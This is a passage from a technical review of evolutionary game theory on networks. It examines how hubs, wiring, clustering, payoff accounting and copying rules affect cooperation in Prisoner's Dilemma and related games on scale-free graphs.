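In the simulations with a small reserve, cooperation instead fluctuated strongly around a particular temptation, which indicates a phase transition between a high-cooperation and a low-cooperation state. The mean-field calculation does not predict this because real neighbourhoods differ from the average. A cooperator connected to the cooperating hub and two other cooperators in the group earns 3. A defector whose only cooperating contacts are that player and the hub earns 2b, which is less than 3 if b is below 1.5. At low temptations, small groups of cooperators can therefore survive long enough to grow. At high temptations, the few cooperators that the hub creates are mostly isolated, and their neighbours soon convert them back to defection.

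The proof shows that two opposing hubs can coexist indefinitely, but not how often this happens on a scale-free graph. An ordinary hub doesn't link to everyone in a large group. However, Floría and colleagues report that simulations on scale-free graphs often produce similar local arrangements, in which permanently opposed hubs compete for the neighbours they share.

### Why hubs help most when S is positive

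In the dipole model, a slightly negative S greatly increases the reserve needed to guarantee that the cooperating hub never switches. With S = −0.1 and 4,000 players in the middle group, the reserve must have at least 408 members instead of eight, because it has to make up for the 0.1 that the hub could lose to each of the 4,000.

The payoff S also determines how easily a hub can recover after switching from defection to cooperation. In the first example, just after the hub copies the other hub, most of its 50 low-degree neighbours still defect. If n of them cooperate, the hub earns 1 + n + (50 − n)S. A defector with two links earns at most 3, so cooperation is sure to spread from the hub once the hub earns more than 3.

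| Payoff S | Cooperating neighbours needed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 7 |
| −0.2 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 19 |

With S = 0.5, the hub earns 26 even when all 50 exploit it, and they will begin copying it. This fits Roca and colleagues' argument that hubs help cooperation mainly in Snowdrift. On a graph with equal degrees, Snowdrift players keep switching between the two strategies. If degrees are unequal, the best-connected players tend to settle on cooperation and lead much of the population to cooperate too.

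This can happen even at S = 0, where the hub in the table needs just three cooperating neighbours, so Roca and colleagues are too strict in saying that it happens only when S is above zero. But the number of cooperating neighbours needed rises steadily as S falls, which fits the weaker effect in most of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The same degrees, wired differently

If a defecting hub usually needs another hub to convert it, cooperation should depend on how hubs connect as well as on how many neighbours they have. Results from the randomised scale-free graphs described earlier are consistent with this, as is Santos and Pacheco's 2005 study, in which cooperation fell when the correlations that growth creates between linked nodes were removed.

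The sources disagree about how much cooperation depends on links between hubs. Szabó and Fáth write that cutting these links eliminates cooperation. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) report in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* that cooperation drops considerably but stays above the level on graphs with nearly equal degrees.

Their own simulations support the milder version. They randomised the links in Barabási–Albert graphs with 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, without changing any node's degree. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation on the rewired graphs disappeared at a lower temptation than on the originals, but at a higher one than on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

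The rewired graphs also sustained cooperation in a different way. After the population had settled, Poncela and colleagues followed each player for another 10,000 rounds. Very few cooperated throughout, even fewer than on Erdős–Rényi graphs. For temptations between about 1.2 and 1.9, most players switched between cooperating and defecting, and they accounted for most of the cooperation. The permanent cooperators sometimes formed several separate clusters, whereas on Barabási–Albert graphs they form a single cluster. Poncela and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to this fragmentation, since separated cooperators have fewer partners to earn from and more defectors around them. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations show only that the two changes occur together.

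Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, found that more links between hubs do not always mean more cooperation. They also began with Barabási–Albert graphs, with 1,024 nodes and an average degree of 4, and swapped links to produce many graphs with the same list of degrees. To describe the wiring, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products, and divided the sum by the largest total possible for those degrees. This index is close to 1 when well-connected nodes link mainly to one another. The lowest value they could produce was about 0.3.

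Cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma peaked at an index of about 0.4. At a temptation of 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked there, and most hubs defected when the index was high. This finding is consistent with the drop in cooperation after random rewiring if an ordinary Barabási–Albert graph lies near the peak and rewiring moves it away.

Nath and colleagues attribute the decline at high values to defection spreading from hub to hub. In a ten-node example with two linked hubs, the cooperating hub copies the defecting one with probability 0.207 if it picks it. The probability was similar, 0.18, in the first round of the 50-neighbour example, but the cooperating hub there was protected because only 1 of its 51 neighbours was a hub. If half of them had been defecting hubs with similar incomes, it would have picked one in about half the rounds. A few links between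 hubs therefore let cooperation spread at little risk, while many links expose cooperating hubs to more defecting ones.

Fixed degrees may also contribute to the decline, because each extra link between two hubs replaces a link that each could have had to a low-degree neighbour. When the index is near 1, many low-degree players probably have no hub to copy, and hubs have fewer low-degree neighbours. When such neighbours copy a hub, they raise its income if it cooperates and lower it if it defects. The simulations don't separate this effect from the spread of defection between hubs.

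### Triangles

Wiring also determines a graph's clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, forming a triangle. The coefficient is close to zero on a large Barabási–Albert graph and high in most social networks.

In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008), Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora varied the number of triangles while keeping the degree distribution the same. Their graphs had 5,000 nodes and grew by a modified Barabási–Albert process. Each new node made its first link with a preference for well-connected nodes. Each of its two other links went, with an adjustable probability, to a neighbour of the node it had just joined, which closed a triangle. The average degree of a node's neighbours hardly depended on its own degree, so the comparison largely avoids the effect of hubs linking preferentially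 to hubs.

On graphs with a clustering coefficient of 0.65, nearly everyone cooperated in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma up to a temptation to defect of b = 2. Cooperation then collapsed between b = 2 and b = 2.5. On graphs without triangles, cooperation declined steadily from b = 1 but approached zero more gradually.

Assenza and colleagues attribute the high plateau to the low-degree players around hubs. Without triangles, these players get most of their payoff from the hub. With triangles, they also get payoff from one another, so they don't immediately follow if the hub starts defecting. In a group with no outside contacts, this only delays the change, since the star with added links showed that a defecting centre eventually converts all its neighbours. On a larger graph, the delay might give the hub time to copy another hub that cooperates.

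Triangles keep cooperation high for longer as b rises, but it then collapses suddenly because no group of hubs is protected from defection. On graphs without triangles, defection spreads from players with few contacts to those with more, and nearly all players above a certain degree still cooperate. When Assenza and colleagues compared graphs with the same overall level of cooperation, either 35 or 5 per cent, defection had reached players of every degree on the highly clustered ones.

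Nath and colleagues doubt that clustering helps cooperation, because cooperation fell in their graphs as the clustering coefficient around cooperating hubs rose. But the number of links between hubs also rose, so clustering may not explain the fall. Assenza and colleagues' graphs are a better test of clustering because they keep the number of links between hubs more nearly constant.

### When hubs break up clusters of cooperators

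Triangles can also form compact neighbourhoods whose members link mostly to each other. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied these neighbourhoods by placing the nodes of a graph on a disc. Well-connected nodes lie near the centre, and the angle represents similarity, so nodes at similar angles are more likely to share a link. A metric cluster is a group of nodes that occupies one continuous range of angles.

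Kleineberg used the Fermi rule and a much harsher game than the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The graphs had 20,000 nodes and an average degree of about 6. Half the players always cooperated at the start, but Kleineberg varied where they were:

- Cooperators in random positions nearly always died out.
- Cooperators placed mainly on hubs brought about high cooperation, but only if degrees were unequal enough.
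- Cooperators placed in a single metric cluster survived if the clustering coefficient exceeded about 0.5, the cluster had more than about 1,000 members, and degrees were not too unequal. In terms of the power law, the last condition means an exponent above about 2.5; lower exponents mean greater inequality.

Starting with a connected group of cooperators spread over many angles did not sustain cooperation, because defectors could still surround the group. In a metric cluster, where cooperators are close together on the disc, only those near the edge meet many defectors, and a larger cluster has proportionally less edge. Hubs weaken this protection because their links reach across the disc and connect cooperators inside the cluster to defectors outside it. Greater inequality of degree therefore reduces cooperation when cooperators start in such a cluster.

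Two real networks show the same contrast. On a map of internet connections with 5,162 nodes and very unequal degrees, cooperation survived for a wider range of payoffs if it began on hubs than if it began in a metric cluster. On a network of 1,905 scientific co-authors, which has more triangles and less unequal degrees, cooperation survived better if it began in a metric cluster.

These results depend partly on arranging the cooperators in advance, but metric clusters can also form on their own. Kleineberg started a milder game, with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, with cooperators in random positions. Cooperation declined at first while the surviving cooperators became concentrated at certain angles, and then it spread outwards from there.

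### What unequal degrees explain by themselves

Comparing the Erdős–Rényi graph with the rewired scale-free graph of Poncela and colleagues gives the best available estimate of the effect of unequal degrees alone. Both graphs are randomly wired and have the same average degree, and neither has the links between old hubs that growth produces. Cooperation survives at higher temptations to defect on the scale-free graph. Consistent with this, *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports intermediate levels of cooperation on exponential networks, whose degrees vary less than those of scale-free networks.

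Unequal degrees produce some of the links that allow one hub to convert another, even when a graph is wired at random with no preference for such links. On a randomly wired graph, the expected number of links between two nodes is roughly the product of their degrees divided by the sum of all degrees. With 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, that sum is 16,000, so the expected number of links is about 0.6 between two hubs of degree 100 and about 0.006 between two nodes of degree 10.

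The list of degrees also cannot predict the outcome from a random start. Poncela and colleagues used a mean-field calculation that tracked cooperation separately for players of each degree but ignored who was linked to whom. When half the players of every degree cooperated at the start, it predicted no cooperation at any temptation above 1, for both scale-free and Poisson degree distributions, although cooperation is common in simulations. Its predictions were closer to the simulations only when all players above a certain degree started as cooperators and everyone else as defectors. Unequal degrees evidently help cooperation in particular neighbourhoods, where a cooperating hub has enough cooperators around it to do better than defectors, and averages by degree omit this local detail.

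In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with accumulated payoffs and the discrete replicator rule, degree variance can therefore explain why cooperation does better on a randomly wired scale-free graph than on an Erdős–Rényi graph. It can't explain the further advantage of the Barabási–Albert graph, which comes from wiring, or the wide differences Nath and colleagues found among graphs with identical degrees.

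## When unequal degree stops helping: payoffs, costs and copying rules

A hub earns more than its neighbours because it plays more games and its payoffs from all of them are added together. When researchers changed how the model counts payoffs, or how players respond to them, the advantage of unequal graphs for cooperation often shrank or disappeared.

### One hub and one defector under different accountings

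The cooperating hub in the earlier example has 20 neighbours, 12 of which cooperate. The defector next to it has two neighbours, both cooperators. With b = 1.5, their accumulated payoffs are 12 and 3. Averaging each payoff over the player's contacts, or charging a fixed cost for each contact, gives the following figures.

| Accounting | Hub earns | Defector earns | Who might copy the other |
|---|---|---|---|
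| Accumulated | 12 | 3 | The defector |
| Averaged | 0.6 | 1.5 | The hub |
| Accumulated, each contact costs 0.25 | 7 | 2.5 | The defector |
| Accumulated, each contact costs 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Accumulated, each contact costs 0.75 | −3 | 1.5 | The hub |

Averaging payoffs over contacts reverses the order, so the defector now earns more than the cooperating hub. A cooperator can average at most 1, while a defector with b = 1.5 averages more than that once over two thirds of its neighbours cooperate. Even if all the hub's other neighbours cooperated, the hub would average only 0.95. Hubs also become more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more, because the copying rule divides the gap in earnings by the largest possible gap, which is now b for every pair of players rather than larger for hubs. If the hub compares itself with this defector, it copies the defector with probability 0.9/1.5,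 or 0.6.

Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, simulated accumulated and averaged payoffs on Barabási–Albert graphs with 10,000 players and an average degree of 4. With averaged payoffs, cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift fell to about the level of regular and random graphs. They also tested intermediate cases by dividing each player's total payoff by k^d, where k is the player's number of contacts, d = 0 gives accumulated payoffs and d = 1 gives averaged payoffs. Cooperation fell steadily as d rose, at every temptation between 1 and 2. The hub in the example would have a higher payoff than the defector until d reached about 0.6.

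Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, found the same gradual decline in cooperation to the level of regular graphs. Strategies still spread mainly from players with more neighbours to those with fewer. Cooperators still occupied the hubs after partial averaging had reduced overall cooperation to a moderate level.

Tomassini and colleagues also tested how much cooperation depends on hubs by letting it settle at b = 1.8, then turning between one and five cooperating hubs into defectors. With accumulated payoffs, about a sixth of the populations never recovered their earlier level of cooperation. With averaged payoffs, the same change had no noticeable effect.

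Averaging also changes the game itself, as Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, point out. They use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. (For the rest of this section, a ratio b/c always refers to this benefit and cost, while b alone is still the temptation.)

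In a star with 20 outer players, suppose each act of cooperation gives a neighbour a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1. With accumulated payoffs, every cooperator loses 1 for each benefit of 5 it gives. Averaging divides the centre's payoff by 20, so the centre loses only 0.05 for each benefit of 5, while an outer player loses 1 to raise the centre's average by 0.25. Most of the population therefore has a much lower ratio of benefit to cost than with accumulated payoffs.

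Cooperation has the advantage when a population with rare copying errors spends more time in full cooperation than in full defection. Maciejewski and colleagues calculated that, on a very large star where payoffs only slightly affect copying, this requires a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 3 if payoffs are accumulated and is impossible at any ratio if they are averaged.

### A price on every contact

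Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, added a cost that cooperators and defectors both pay for each game they play. This doesn't change the differences in earnings when everyone has the same number of neighbours, because everyone pays the same total, but when degrees are unequal, hubs pay most. Masuda found that even a relatively small cost removes the benefit of unequal graphs. Hubs then earn less than others and stop spreading cooperation, and players with few contacts determine the outcome.

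The hub in the example has 12 cooperating neighbours, so its payoff stays above the defector's until the cost per contact reaches 0.5. If only six neighbours cooperated, that limit would be about 0.17.

A participation cost is equivalent to adding the same negative constant to all four payoffs. In a well-mixed population, adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect which strategy spreads, but Luthi and colleagues show that it can when degrees are unequal and payoffs accumulate. Adding β to every payoff adds βk to the total of a player with k neighbours, so the difference between player j's total and player i's changes by β(k_j − k_i). A positive β helps hubs whichever strategy they use, and a negative β hurts them.

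Adding a constant to every payoff, or subtracting one, has a large effect in simulations. Luthi and colleagues played Snowdrift on graphs with 4,900 nodes. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free graphs appeared to sustain less cooperation than square lattices. When they added 1, scale-free graphs sustained no more cooperation than Erdős–Rényi graphs, and results varied widely between runs. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 lowered cooperation, while adding 5 led to high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. A large positive constant probably makes hubs very unlikely to copy their neighbours, so the result depends on which strategy the hubs start with.

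Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself by playing safe, which is P in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt and S in Snowdrift. With this correction, adding a constant to every payoff no longer changes the result. Unequal degrees still raised cooperation, though less than with ordinary accumulated payoffs.

Many of the studies described so far set P = 0, so their payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (including the weak version) and the Stag Hunt already satisfy the correction. The correction matters in Snowdrift, where it removes the guaranteed gain from each additional neighbour that Roca and colleagues consider the source of the hubs' advantage. With corrected payoffs, the outcome on scale-free graphs ranged from full cooperation to full defection, depending on T and S. With uncorrected payoffs, Santos and colleagues had found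 that cooperators won throughout.

### When only cooperators pay

In the game with a benefit and a cost, a cooperating hub bears a cost for every defecting neighbour. *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno, 2011) tested whether hubs would do better with fewer games. In each round, every player chose a limited number of its neighbours at random to play with, and other players could also choose it. The study used Barabási–Albert graphs with 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4.

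For benefit-to-cost ratios between 4 and 4.9, an intermediate limit on the number of partners made the population more likely to end in full cooperation than no limit. Limits of about ten partners or fewer always did worse. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating with a defector costs nothing, a limit never helped, but only a tight limit did much harm, because cooperation reached the level it had without a limit even when the limit was far below the degree of the largest hub.

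The cost can also be a fixed total that a cooperator divides among its neighbours. A hub with 20 neighbours then pays a total of 1 instead of 20. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports that this makes cooperators on scale-free graphs far more successful than when they pay separately for each neighbour.

### The case for accumulated payoffs

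Most studies of unequal graphs use accumulated payoffs, with good reason. Luthi and colleagues argue that people in real social networks do have different numbers of contacts, and that those with many have managed to make and keep them. Averaging payoffs ignores this difference. Maciejewski and colleagues add that only accumulation lets everyone play the same game, which is necessary for a fair comparison between graphs.

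The same researchers acknowledge that someone with many contacts may see each of them less often, which averaging payoffs roughly captures. Tomassini and colleagues also object that links in a Barabási–Albert graph cost nothing to form, and that the population starts out on a graph that already favours cooperation.

The sensitivity to an added constant is a less serious objection than it first appears, because zero has a definite meaning when payoffs are accumulated. It is what a player earns from a contact it doesn't have. If mutual defection yields zero, two defectors are no worse off than if they had never met, but if it yields less than zero, meeting harms them both, and it is reasonable that players with many contacts should suffer most. The constant therefore describes a real feature of the situation, and a modeller has to justify it. Masuda similarly concludes that the baseline payoff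 is irrelevant when degrees are equal but essential when they are not.

Accumulated payoffs are a sensible choice when mutual defection is no worse than no contact, but not when each relationship takes effort to maintain. Limiting how many partners a hub can meet in a round weakens the result less than deducting from the hub's payoff for each partner, at least in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

Maciejewski and colleagues also examined what happens when games take time. In each step of their simulation, a randomly chosen player either played one game with a random neighbour or considered copying one. A player's payoffs accumulated until the player copied someone, then reset to zero. Scale-free graphs sustained more cooperation than lattices when players considered copying often, but the two had almost the same level of cooperation when players played many games between these decisions.

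This is because earnings also become unequal on lattices. Some players happen to play more games than others and so earn more. They are then less likely to copy a neighbour, which lets them keep their earnings and add to them. After many games, these players are almost as far ahead of the rest as hubs are on a scale-free graph, even though everyone on the lattice has the same number of neighbours.

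### Copying the best, the better group or nobody

The denominator in the discrete replicator rule is debatable because it makes hubs slow to copy their neighbours. Luthi and colleagues find it odd that a cooperator should be safer when more defectors surround it. They replace the denominator with the difference between the most the neighbour could earn and the least the player could earn. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference depends on the neighbour's degree but not the player's. A cooperator with 20 neighbours and a payoff of 1 then copies a defector with two neighbours and a payoff of 3 with probability two thirds instead of one fifteenth. They still found more cooperation on scale-free graphs than on random ones, so the hubs' advantage doesn't depend entirely on their slowness to copy.

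Unconditional imitation changes the comparison more. Roca and colleagues tested it on the same three kinds of graph as the discrete replicator rule.

| Game | Cooperation as degrees become more unequal |
|---|---|
| Snowdrift | Rises |
| Stag Hunt | Falls |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Appears to peak on Erdős–Rényi graphs |

Only the Snowdrift result matches the one for the discrete replicator rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma result agrees with Durán and Mulet's comparison of random regular and Poisson graphs, but it also implies that more inequality can undo the gain. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) likewise concludes that moderate inequality is better than the extremes in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

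The weak Prisoner's Dilemma may again be an exception. Tomassini and colleagues found that scale-free graphs still sustained more cooperation than regular and random ones in that game under unconditional imitation, but at high temptations they sustained clearly less than under the discrete replicator rule. At b = 1.8, cooperation collapsed early in about a fifth of the runs and never recovered.

They trace the collapses to everyone updating at once. If a defecting hub is the highest earner in its neighbourhood, all its cooperating neighbours become defectors in the same round, and defection can spread further before the hub's loss of income has any effect. When players updated one at a time, the first few conversions reduced the hub's income and made it less attractive for the rest to copy. Cooperation was then higher and varied much less between runs. By contrast, timing makes little difference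 under the discrete replicator rule.

Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, designed a rule under which random graphs do better than scale-free ones. Each player compares the average earnings of the cooperators and the defectors among itself and all its neighbours, then adopts the more successful strategy. Earnings also build up over several rounds before resetting to zero, which the researchers call payoff memory.

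In one study of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, the graphs had 1,024 players and an average degree of 6. When the temptation to defect, b, was 1.9 and the memory was 30 rounds, cooperation was close to zero on Barabási–Albert graphs and regular graphs but fairly high on random graphs. Random graphs had the most cooperation for b between about 1.6 and 2. At b = 1.5, Barabási–Albert graphs still supported widespread cooperation.

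The comparison between groups changes the ranking, rather than memory. When Zhang and colleagues added memory to the discrete replicator rule, Barabási–Albert graphs remained the best. A hub with 12 cooperating and 8 defecting neighbours shows why comparing groups may matter. Suppose the hub cooperates and earns 12, while each cooperating neighbour earns 1 and each defecting neighbour earns 3. Under the discrete replicator rule, the hub would never copy its neighbours, because it earns more than they do. Under the new rule, the 13 cooperators, including the hub, average 24/13, or about 1.8. This is less than the defectors' average of 3, so the hub becomes a defector. In the simulations, cooperators were no more common on hubs than elsewhere.

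Under the best-response rule, players ignore their neighbours' earnings. Each player switches, with some probability, to whichever strategy would earn it more against its current neighbours. If n of its k neighbours cooperate, it compares n + (k − n)S from cooperating with nT from defecting. Only the share of cooperators, n/k, affects which is larger, so a hub and a player with few neighbours favour the same strategy when that share is the same. Roca and colleagues found almost no difference between random, regular and scale-free graphs under this rule, except that some lattices shifted the outcome of the Stag Hunt.

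In *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks*, Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025) replaced copying with an aspiration level shared by all players. Players compare their average payoff per neighbour with this level and tend to switch strategy if they fall short. A second parameter sets how often they act against this rule. Because players don't look at each other's payoffs, a hub can't spread its strategy by earning more.

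The rule can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any well-connected players. Suppose everyone defects in the weak version, the aspiration level is 0.5 and players always follow the rule. All earn 0, which is below their aspiration level, so if they update simultaneously, all switch to cooperation. They then earn 1 per neighbour and have no reason to switch again. This works on any graph in which everyone has a neighbour, so full defection is no longer an absorbing state. In simulations, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found significant cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate aspirations, highly rational players and simultaneous updating.

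### When payoffs barely affect copying

Mathematicians often study weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, the opposite extreme from unconditional imitation. Chance then accounts for most changes of strategy, and exact results become possible. Weak selection also reduces the effect of the graph. As Roca and colleagues lowered the influence of payoffs a thousandfold under the Fermi rule, Barabási–Albert graphs made less and less difference to cooperation.

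The best-known result comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). On a large regular graph with death–birth updating, natural selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where b is the benefit of a cooperative act, c is its cost and k is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, the benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost. Having fewer neighbours makes cooperation easier because cooperators meet one another more often.

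The threshold depends heavily on the updating rule. In *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, Cassese (2018) notes that it rises to k + 2 if players also weigh their own strategy when choosing whom to imitate. Under birth–death updating, in which a successful player's offspring replaces a random neighbour, defection always wins.

The rule makes a similar difference in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. Roca and colleagues describe a result by Ohtsuki and Nowak that reduces the effect of a large random regular graph to a single number, Δ. Under weak selection, the population behaves as if it were well mixed and playing a game with S + Δ in place of S and T − Δ in place of T. For death–birth updating,

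Δ = [k + S − (T − 1)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

(Roca and colleagues print this formula under a different rule, but Cassese's labelling is the one that leads to b/c > k.)

With k = 4, S = 0 and T = 1.5, Δ is 0.35. The population then behaves as if S were 0.35 and T were 1.15, which is a Snowdrift game with 70 per cent cooperators. If each player instead compares itself with one random neighbour, as under the Fermi rule, Δ is [S − (T − 1)]/(k − 2), or −0.25. The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperation dies out. Even when all players have the same degree, changing the copying rule can therefore reduce cooperation from 70 per cent to zero.

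Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2017) extended the death–birth threshold to any graph in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. Their method traces strategies back in time. Each player took its strategy from a neighbour, which had taken it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, until the histories of any two players meet at a common source. Let t_n be the average time back to that source for two players at the ends of a random walk of n steps, starting from a node chosen in proportion to its degree. With averaged payoffs, selection favours cooperation if

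b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

Players two steps apart compete for the same empty site. A cooperator helps its neighbours, who are one step away, while its competitors receive help from players three steps away from the cooperator. Cooperation can succeed only if cooperators are more closely related to their own neighbours than to their competitors' neighbours, so t₃ must be larger than t₁. On a regular graph with N players who each have k neighbours, the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k as N grows. For 100 players with six neighbours each, it is 6.68, the value that *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* gives for regular graphs.

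Degree variance alone doesn't determine this threshold. On a star, a walk of one or three steps always leads from the centre to an outer player or the reverse. All such pairs are equivalent, so t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Linking the centres of two large stars gives a threshold of 5/2, even though the joined graph and a single large star both have very high degree variance and an average degree of about 2.

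For less extreme graphs, a rough estimate assumes that two histories leaving the same node take the same time to meet again, whichever node they leave. Allen and colleagues' equations then give a threshold of (τ − 2)/(τ/⟨k⟩ − 2), where τ = N⟨k⟩²/⟨k²⟩. For 200 players with an average degree of 4, this is about 4.13 on a random regular graph, 4.16 on an Erdős–Rényi graph and 4.28 on a Barabási–Albert graph. More degree variance makes cooperation slightly harder, though the difference disappears in very large graphs. With accumulated payoffs and the discrete replicator rule, by contrast, unequal graphs have a large advantage.

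A player's position still matters under weak selection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours. This result is about a cooperator that already occupies a hub, whereas the threshold above also accounts for how defectors would fare there.

Morita (2008) finds in *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* that, under birth–death updating, degree variance has the same effect as letting neighbouring players swap places, which pushes the population towards the well-mixed outcome. By Morita's formula, the variance of an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 4 is equivalent to swaps making up 14 per cent of all events. For a Barabási–Albert graph with 120,000 nodes, the figure is about 70 per cent. The approximation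 fits simulations well on Erdős–Rényi graphs but less well on Barabási–Albert graphs, because it ignores how a player's surroundings depend on the player's degree.

Cassese reaches a more favourable conclusion for unequal degrees. Cassese's equation applies to large graphs made up of communities, each with its own fixed degree of at least 3 and few links to the others. It averages the effects of the communities' degrees, weighted by community size. For these graphs, Cassese proves that a b/c above the average degree is enough for cooperation under death–birth updating.

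The equation sets a lower threshold than this. The threshold is a weighted average of the players' degrees, in which a player with k neighbours has weight k/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], so players with few neighbours count most. If half the players have three neighbours and half have nine, the threshold is about 3.9, compared with 6 on a regular graph with the same average degree.

This gain depends on keeping players of different degrees in separate communities, and it may be partly an artefact, because the equation follows a single share of cooperators for the whole graph. With b/c = 5 and few links between communities, one would expect players with three neighbours to cooperate and players with nine to defect, rather than everyone to cooperate. If the same players were linked at random, three quarters of the links from players with three neighbours would lead to players with nine, and the threshold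 would be about 6, according to the estimate based on Allen and colleagues' equations.

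## Players who never switch: how permanent cooperation takes hold

A cooperation level of 50 per cent can mean that half the players always cooperate, or that all of them cooperate half the time. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, distinguished between these cases by following each player after the overall level had settled. Some players cooperated in every round (permanent cooperators), some never did (permanent defectors), and the rest kept switching (fluctuating players).

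### Three groups in a settled population

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs with 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, using accumulated payoffs and the discrete replicator rule. Each player was equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. Each simulation first ran for 5,000 rounds, then in blocks of 1,000 rounds until the share of cooperators stopped drifting. The researchers then recorded every player's strategy for another 10,000 rounds. They averaged their results over at least 1,000 runs with different graphs and starting arrangements.

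Poncela and colleagues write the level of cooperation as

c = ρ_c + ρ_f · T_c,

where c is the average share of players cooperating in a round, ρ_c is the share who are permanent cooperators, ρ_f is the share who fluctuate, and T_c is the average fraction of the time that fluctuating players spend cooperating. Permanent defectors make up the rest of the population and add nothing to c. If 20 per cent of players always cooperate and another 60 per cent do so half the time, c is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5.

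On Erdős–Rényi graphs, all the cooperation comes from permanent cooperators when the temptation to defect, b, is just above 1. Their number drops abruptly as b rises, and over a range of b nearly every player switches between cooperating and defecting. On Barabási–Albert graphs, these fluctuating players contribute to cooperation at every value of b but never make up nearly the whole population. Barabási–Albert graphs have fewer permanent cooperators than Erdős–Rényi graphs at low b, but the number declines gradually, so they have more at moderate and high b.

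The three groups exist because of the copying rule, as Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues (2008) explain in *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations*. Under the discrete replicator rule, players never copy a neighbour who earned less than they did, so a player who always earns more than its neighbours who use the other strategy will never switch. Under the Fermi rule, a cooperator next to a defector has some chance of switching in every round, so it could not be strictly permanent.

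The groups don't depend on players updating simultaneously, and they also appear in the full Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 2008 simulations on Barabási–Albert graphs, they were present for temptations up to 2.3 and values of S down to −0.25.

A permanent cooperator and a permanent defector can rarely be neighbours, because one would usually earn more in some round and the other could then copy it. They can be neighbours only if they tie in every round. For example, when b = 1.5, a cooperator earning 3 ties with a defector that has two cooperating neighbours. If b is irrational, such ties are impossible, so on a connected graph fluctuating players always separate the two permanent groups.

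The dipole model contains all three groups, and the middle one fluctuates. If the members of that group have no links to one another and the reserve is relatively small, the 2008 formulas imply that at b = 1.5 a member cooperates, on average, for 5 rounds and then defects for 7.5. T_c is therefore 5/12.5, which is the 40 per cent cooperation mentioned earlier.

On Barabási–Albert graphs, the length of a fluctuating player's spells of cooperation depends strongly on its degree. Those with the most neighbours can cooperate for thousands of rounds before switching, which makes them hard to tell from permanent cooperators. A player with a 1 in 100,000 chance of switching each round, for example, has about a 90 per cent chance of cooperating throughout the 10,000 rounds of observation. Some of the players counted as permanent may therefore only be very slow to switch.

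### What makes a cooperator safe

A cooperator switches only by copying a defector who earned more. If k_c of its neighbours are permanent cooperators, it earns at least k_c in every round. A neighbouring defector with n cooperating neighbours earns bn. The cooperator will not copy this defector if bn is at most k_c, which means the defector has at most k_c/b cooperating neighbours.

A cooperator cluster is a connected group of permanent cooperators. The cluster is stable if the condition holds for each member and every defector that might appear next to it. Members whose neighbours all belong to the cluster are safe because they have no defector to copy. As long as one such cluster exists, the population cannot end in full defection at that temptation, though it could still end in full cooperation if it has no permanent defectors.

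Suppose b = 1.5 and everyone on the graph has four neighbours. A cooperator on the border of a cluster has at most three neighbours inside it. With three, it is sure to earn 3, which makes it safe from defectors with up to two cooperating neighbours. But a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6, so a border cooperator can still switch to defection.

On a graph with unequal degrees, the border cooperator could have five neighbours inside the cluster and face a defector with only three neighbours. The defector can earn at most 4.5, while the cooperator always earns at least 5, so the cooperator will not switch to the defector's strategy, whatever the defector's other neighbours do.

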